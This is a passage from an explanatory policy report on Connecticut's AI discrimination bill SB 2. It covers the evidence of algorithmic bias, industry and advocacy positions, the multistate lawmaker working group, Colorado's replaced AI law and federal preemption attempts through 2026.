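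The bill's supporters agreed that the laws applied but said that victims could rarely use them. Consumer Reports (2025) said that "black box" systems make cases hard to bring, partly because the software replaces a human decision-maker whose intent a court could examine. EPIC (2025), a privacy research group, pointed out that Connecticut residents had no way of knowing whether a company had used AI to make decisions about them. Matthew Scherer (2024) of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) had made a similar point in *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2*.

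If screening software that marks down women rejects a woman's job application, federal law does not require her to prove that the employer meant to discriminate, as Scherer explained. She can start by showing that the employer's selection method puts women at a disadvantage for that job, and the employer must then show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. But to show the disadvantage, she has to know that the employer used software, and she needs its results for many other applicants, which only the employer or the vendor has. A lawyer could demand those records once she sued, but she might never find a reason to sue.

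SB 2's notice would have told her about the software, but only the stronger versions of the bill, which required companies to look for discrimination themselves, would have helped uncover the pattern. That duty went well beyond existing law. The main discrimination provision in Lamont's SB 1249 stated that AI is no defense, which changed very little. CBIA called it a clarification of existing law, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and three other groups wrote in a letter that the point "has never been in doubt".

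The evidence that automated decisions cause harm is mixed in quality. The best study Consumer Reports cited, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in *Science*, examined an algorithm that many hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the sickest patients but predicted who would cost the most. Since hospitals had spent less on Black patients who were just as sick, the algorithm underestimated their needs. The researchers could find this because they had records for many patients, which supports the case for testing. But the May 2025 version of SB 2 exempted most hospitals, so it would not have helped these patients.

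Consumer Reports' hiring examples are more like anecdotes. One résumé screener reportedly rated playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the best signs of a good employee, a story that goes back to a 2018 Quartz article. MIT Technology Review reporters found that an interview tool gave high marks for English to someone who had answered in German. These examples show that companies have sold bad software, but not how often it keeps someone from getting a job. Consumer Reports also mentioned a sepsis-prediction tool that did little better than a coin flip, but that is a failure of accuracy, and SB 2's duty of care was about discrimination.

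EPIC's example about loans is wrong or at least badly misleading. It cited a Forbes article with the headline claim that AI bias caused lenders to deny 80% of Black mortgage applicants. The number probably comes from a 2021 investigation by The Markup, a news site, which found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. EPIC's housing example is better, but it also supports the bill's opponents. A woman sued after she lost an apartment because of an AI-generated score, so existing law gave at least one person a way to challenge such a decision.

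The Consumer Federation of America's letter cited ProPublica's reporting on Cigna, a health insurer that secretly used an algorithm to reject claims in bulk. According to the letter, Cigna threatened to fire a doctor who took longer to review the claims. This is good evidence that a human reviewer may do little more than approve the software's recommendations. It also helps explain why advocates disliked the April 2025 exclusion for decisions in which a person had considered the data.

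### Divisions among companies and advocates

Technology companies did not all agree with Lamont. CT Mirror reported that when the Senate voted in 2024, Microsoft and IBM favored the bill and Google had moved from opposed to neutral. The Consumer Technology Association, which has more than 1,000 members, most of them small or mid-sized companies, opposed the bill. BSA, a trade group for business software companies, urged Colorado to keep its own bill aligned with SB 2.

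The support from large companies makes it hard to believe that the whole industry saw SB 2 as a reason to leave, but it doesn't prove that the bill would be cheap to comply with. Microsoft and IBM can afford compliance staff, and rules that burden their smaller competitors may even help them. David Zboray, the operations manager at VRSim, argued the reverse, that fair rules would stop a few tech giants from taking over the market.

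Many advocacy groups, meanwhile, thought the bill was too weak. The ACLU of Connecticut (2025) and Consumer Reports wanted a private right of action, which would let injured people sue instead of relying on the attorney general. In *Connecticut's landmark Artificial Intelligence bill clears the Senate*, Consumer Reports warned that companies might ignore the law because they expected little enforcement. The group also wanted to replace the duty of reasonable care with a direct ban on discriminatory systems, because it feared a company could do the paperwork, discriminate anyway and still have a legal presumption in its favor.

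The NAACP's Connecticut conference opposed the 2025 draft unless the committee closed its loopholes. In 2024 Scherer had advised waiting, until the next session if necessary, because parts of the bill might undermine existing civil rights law. Lamont also thought the first version was premature, but CDT wanted the extra time to make the bill stronger.

### Whether the cost outweighed the harm

No one in this debate compared the bill's costs with its benefits. The Common Sense Institute mostly left out the effects on consumers, and the advocates did not estimate what businesses would pay. To make their case, opponents would have needed to show how many companies each version covered, what an assessment cost, and how many of those companies would have left Connecticut or stopped using AI. Supporters would have needed to estimate how many residents lose jobs, homes or loans because of faulty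 or biased software, and how many of those cases SB 2 would have prevented. They would also have needed to compare the software with human decision-makers, who also make mistakes and discriminate.

As a rough example, suppose the Chamber of Progress was right about the $224 million cost, and a wrongful rejection costs someone $5,000 on average. The bill would then have had to prevent about 45,000 wrongful rejections to pay for itself, or about 4,500 if the true cost were a tenth of the estimate. This leaves out any value people place on being treated fairly or knowing why a company turned them down.

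The benefits would also have depended on whether companies complied. EPIC and Scherer both pointed to research on a New York City law that requires employers to audit AI hiring tools for bias. Of the 391 employers studied, fewer than 20 had posted the audit reports or notices that the law calls for. The researchers thought this was partly because the law let employers decide whether it covered them. If Connecticut companies had done the same with SB 2, both its costs to them and its benefits to the public would have been smaller than opponents and supporters expected.

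The economic argument became much weaker in May 2025, when the Senate removed the bill's most expensive requirements. CBIA acknowledged the changes in *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) but still worried that "any substantive regulation of AI use" could put off investors. Yet it had supported the disclosure rules in Lamont's own bill a month earlier, saying they would not burden employers too much. CBIA also said human review would force businesses to meet with any consumer who disagreed with a decision, but the bill allowed appeals only over incorrect data and did not require a meeting.

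## The argument that Connecticut should not regulate alone

Opponents of SB 2 argued that Connecticut should not regulate AI alone, an objection that would apply even if the law drove no companies away. They gave three reasons, often together: Connecticut should not go first, differing state laws are expensive for companies that operate nationally, and only Congress should regulate AI.

These reasons lead to different positions once other states start to legislate. Someone who objects only to going first no longer has an objection after another state passes a law. Someone who worries about a patchwork of laws should then want Connecticut to copy that law as closely as possible. Someone who thinks AI is a matter for Congress should oppose every state bill, however many states have already passed laws.

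### What Lamont objected to

Lamont objected to Connecticut going first and to a patchwork of state laws, but he did not say that states had to leave AI to Congress. He told CT Insider in 2024 that he was not convinced anyone wanted "50 states each doing their own thing", or wanted Connecticut to start. If Washington would not lead, he said, maybe the states should, but "you shouldn't have one state doing it." He proposed that the governors act together. In the remarks Lazzaro quoted, he named no other governor and set no deadline, so Maroney would have been holding back his bill for an agreement that might never come.

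The demand for a federal law came mainly from industry. Douglas Johnson, a vice president of the Consumer Technology Association, criticized the states' "piecemeal approach" and wanted a national policy. Speaker Ritter was willing to act once either Congress or other states had done so.

After Colorado passed its law in May 2024, Lamont's objection changed. Government Technology reported in May 2025 that his general concern was being "the first in the region". This makes some sense, because a startup in Stamford is more likely to consider moving to New York than to Denver. But if every governor took this view, no state would act.

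He also feared "a patchwork quilt of regulations", with Connecticut "probably stricter and broader than most". Maroney reduced the bill's requirements that same night, which addressed the complaint about strictness but did not necessarily bring the bill closer to other states' laws.

In the Senate debate, Tony Hwang asked why Connecticut was racing to be first. "What if we're wrong?" he said. Maroney replied that it had never been about being first and asked, "What if we are right?" Neither man really addressed the concern about a patchwork of state laws, which was the better of Lamont's two objections.

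Complying with fifty state laws that had the same definitions and duties would cost a company selling hiring software nationwide little more than complying with one. But if each law defines AI differently or covers different decisions, the company's lawyers have to check the same product again for each state. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored that state's law, thinks opponents exaggerate this problem. In the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), he said that companies facing different privacy laws tend to follow the strictest one everywhere, which is why people saw cookie notices in states that did not require them. That limits the cost, but it also lets the strictest state make rules for everyone else. Johnson's association complained that SB 2's obligations would reach "far beyond Connecticut."

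### Maroney's working group

Maroney had heard the patchwork objection before, when he was working on data privacy. After Colorado passed its privacy law in 2021, he asked Rodriguez how he had done it, and Connecticut passed its own law the next year. The two kept exchanging ideas with legislators in other states and, according to Rodriguez, began discussing AI in 2022.

In May 2023 Maroney announced plans for a larger group. More than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Legislators had already been working together for about eight months when Lamont proposed that governors do the same.

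The group wanted to agree on definitions before its members wrote their bills. Maroney told a conference in late 2023 that this would hopefully make the laws "a little easier for you guys to comply with", according to IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared on the podcast with Rodriguez, recalled that early state privacy bills had used very different concepts, and thought it almost a miracle that the resulting laws were compatible. He said the AI group was meant to avoid doing it "the hard way again."

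The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, organized the meetings and helped find speakers. A steering committee of Democrats and Republicans, chaired by Maroney, chose the topics. Some sessions were open to outside experts, and others only to lawmakers and their staff. The group had more than 200 members from over 45 states by October 2024, when FPF formally announced it (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

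Members of the group could write model bills, but the group did not endorse them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, so those numbers do not show that 200 lawmakers supported SB 2. An open letter published by IAPP that December better shows what members agreed on. About 60 lawmakers from 32 states signed it, including Maroney, Looney, Duff and several Republicans. They expected Congress to do nothing and planned to release draft bills for 2025. They wanted strong privacy laws, human oversight of important systems, and a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision. They cited Colorado's duty of reasonable care as an example of what states had done, but did not list such a duty among their shared beliefs. They agreed on roughly the parts of SB 2 that survived in May 2025.

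FPF withdrew from the group on February 25, 2025, the day before Connecticut's hearing on SB 2. Opponents of state AI laws had been criticizing FPF on social media and elsewhere. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied that FPF was partisan or was trying to bring European-style regulation to the states. He defended the group as a way to prevent a patchwork of conflicting laws, but said FPF was leaving to keep misperceptions about the group from damaging FPF's reputation for neutrality. Pressure from opponents of state laws thus weakened the main effort to make those laws alike.

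The group carried on without FPF. In January 2026 Rodriguez said that it met every two weeks and that students and professors from Princeton were helping to moderate it. He put its size at about 30 legislators, so either it had shrunk a lot or he was counting only regular attendees.

### Colorado's law as a test

SB 2 failed in Connecticut in 2024 but became the model for Colorado's SB 24-205, as Pluribus News reported. Colorado's law had much the same duty of reasonable care, risk assessments and consumer rights as the 2024 version of SB 2, and also left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

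SB 2 covered subjects that Colorado's law did not, including deepfakes and job training. Rodriguez called his law a "chassis" on which Colorado could later build rules for particular industries. The opposition frustrated him because he thought the law mostly required companies to make an effort.

The two bills were so similar that a company that complied in Colorado would already have done much of the work needed to comply in Connecticut. The patchwork objection was therefore fairly weak in early 2025, although Maroney's April draft made the bills less alike by adding duties for integrators. Lamont could still argue that Colorado's law was untested.

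Governor Jared Polis had signed Colorado's AI law despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, and the state delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged it in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. The legislature replaced the law before any court decided whether it was valid. The Colorado House approved the new bill 57-6 (PPC Land, 2026), and Polis signed it on May 14.

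The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law requires notices and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights, when software "materially influences" a consequential decision. The law drops the earlier requirement that companies prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

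Colorado seems to have retreated on discrimination, because it dropped the duty at the center of the old law. Rodriguez himself said in CBS News's *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the first version was "pretty aggressive" and that he was maybe "a little bit ahead of" his time. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) disputes that the change was a retreat, arguing that the new law focuses on the results of AI systems instead of the technology.

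But the new law still covers housing and health care as well as jobs, so it is broader than Connecticut's SB 5. It is closer to the version of SB 2 that the Connecticut Senate passed in May 2025 and Lamont would not accept.

Colorado's experience supports Lamont's caution about going first. The state spent two years arguing over a law that never protected anyone and had to defend it in court, all of which Connecticut avoided. However, Colorado was probably an easier target because no other state had passed a similar law, and each governor who waited for other states to act left it more isolated. If Connecticut and Virginia had joined it, opponents would have had to fight in three states, though they might have sued all three.

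Waiting also did not prevent a patchwork of state laws. From January 2027, an employer with an office in Denver will have to determine whether its software materially influences a decision, and from October, SB 5 will require its Hartford office to determine whether the software makes or substantially influences one. The two tests may turn out to mean nearly the same thing, but the company's lawyers will have to check. Lamont opposed a bill that another state had used as its model, and two years later signed one with different wording and a different scope.

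### Virginia, Texas and the wider retreat

Other states had even less success with bills like SB 2. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted 210 bills from that year, across 42 states, that could affect how private companies build or use AI. About 9% became law, none of them as broad as Colorado's. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025.

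Texas passed a major AI law, HB 149, but it followed a different model. Gluck and colleagues group it with laws on government use of AI that ban certain practices outright. The bill's sponsor, Republican Giovanni Capriglione, sat on the working group's steering committee with Maroney and had signed the December letter. According to FPF, he drafted the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, after local hearings. So even lawmakers who met regularly to coordinate did not always write similar laws.

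MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested in *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025) that Connecticut might be a bellwether for other states. That was true of the original bill, which Colorado used as a model, but less true of the bill's later weakening. Virginia's veto came nearly two months before Maroney gave up the duty of care, and Gluck and colleagues cite SB 2 as one of many bills that lost such requirements before a vote. States were moving toward laws that mainly require disclosure, and Connecticut moved with them. Colorado's replacement law resembles the May 2025 version of SB 2, but that could easily be because the same industries had raised the same objections in both states.

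States retreated mostly from new, separate AI laws and kept regulating some of the same decisions through privacy law. Gluck and colleagues grouped Connecticut's SB 1295 with California's privacy regulations and New Jersey's draft rules, all of which deal with automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. So in 2025 Connecticut was already regulating some consequential decisions along with two larger states, one of them in its own region.

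### Congress and the president

While Maroney was looking for votes, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from enforcing AI laws. On May 13, 2025, the day before the Connecticut Senate voted on SB 2, a US House committee took up a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. The full US House passed the bill on May 22, while SB 2 was waiting on the calendar in Hartford. MultiState thought the moratorium would block even the disclosure rules left in SB 2, but not most of its programs to promote AI.

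Both sides in Hartford used the proposed moratorium to support their case. Opponents saw little point in making companies prepare for rules that Congress might suspend within weeks. Supporters took it as a sign that Congress would rather stop the states than write rules itself. Duff warned that the federal government seemed to be at the mercy of big technology companies. Looney said waiting for national rules would be acceptable, but he saw little chance of getting any.

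Members of the working group organized against the moratorium. Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester prepared an open letter and looked for Republicans to sign it, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*. In the US Senate, Mike Rounds of South Dakota supported the House plan because he thought a "hodgepodge" of state rules was bad for the country. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico answered that Congress would have a better case for overriding the states if it had passed bipartisan AI legislation.

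Heinrich's point matters for SB 2. A moratorium would have ended the patchwork of state laws, but an applicant whom a computer rejected by mistake would have lost her rights under state law and gained no new federal rights to replace them.

The US Senate voted 99-1 on July 1, 2025, to strike the moratorium from the budget bill. By then SB 2 had been dead for almost four weeks. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. One option was to add the moratorium to the annual defense bill, and a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) urged congressional leaders to keep it out. The second attempt also failed.

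President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order required the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the hardest hit because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state.

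The order did not cancel any state law. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, argued that a president has no power to do that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration can sue a state or withhold money, and either may make legislators nervous. Rodriguez asked whether a risk assessment counts as onerous, and worried that each new administration would answer differently. Connecticut still passed SB 5 less than five months after the order.

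The administration kept trying to override state AI laws in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. As of late November, no court had settled the question.

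Congress had meanwhile produced several drafts. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A House Democratic commission on AI opposed it the same day, writing in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the proposal did not "meet the enormity of the moment." By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only one with a plausible chance before the November elections dealt with electricity costs.

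Events so far have not supported the claim that Connecticut should wait for Congress. More than two and a half years after SB 2 first failed, Congress has neither regulated AI in hiring, lending and housing nor overridden the states that do. It made sexual deepfakes a federal crime in May 2025, but many states had banned them by then. Privacy is a discouraging precedent, since the lawmakers wrote in their open letter that Congress last passed a major data privacy law in 1998.

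The prospects for a federal standard may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. The leading bill is now Obernolte and Trahan's narrower FRONTIER Act, which deals with catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Trahan now wants it to set a floor, which would let states keep more protective laws, rather than a ceiling, which would bar states from requiring more than the federal rules do.

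The federal bill would hardly affect SB 2. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but would leave alone state rules for the businesses and people that use AI. Even if Congress passed it, Connecticut could still decide whether a landlord in Hartford has to explain a computer's decision.
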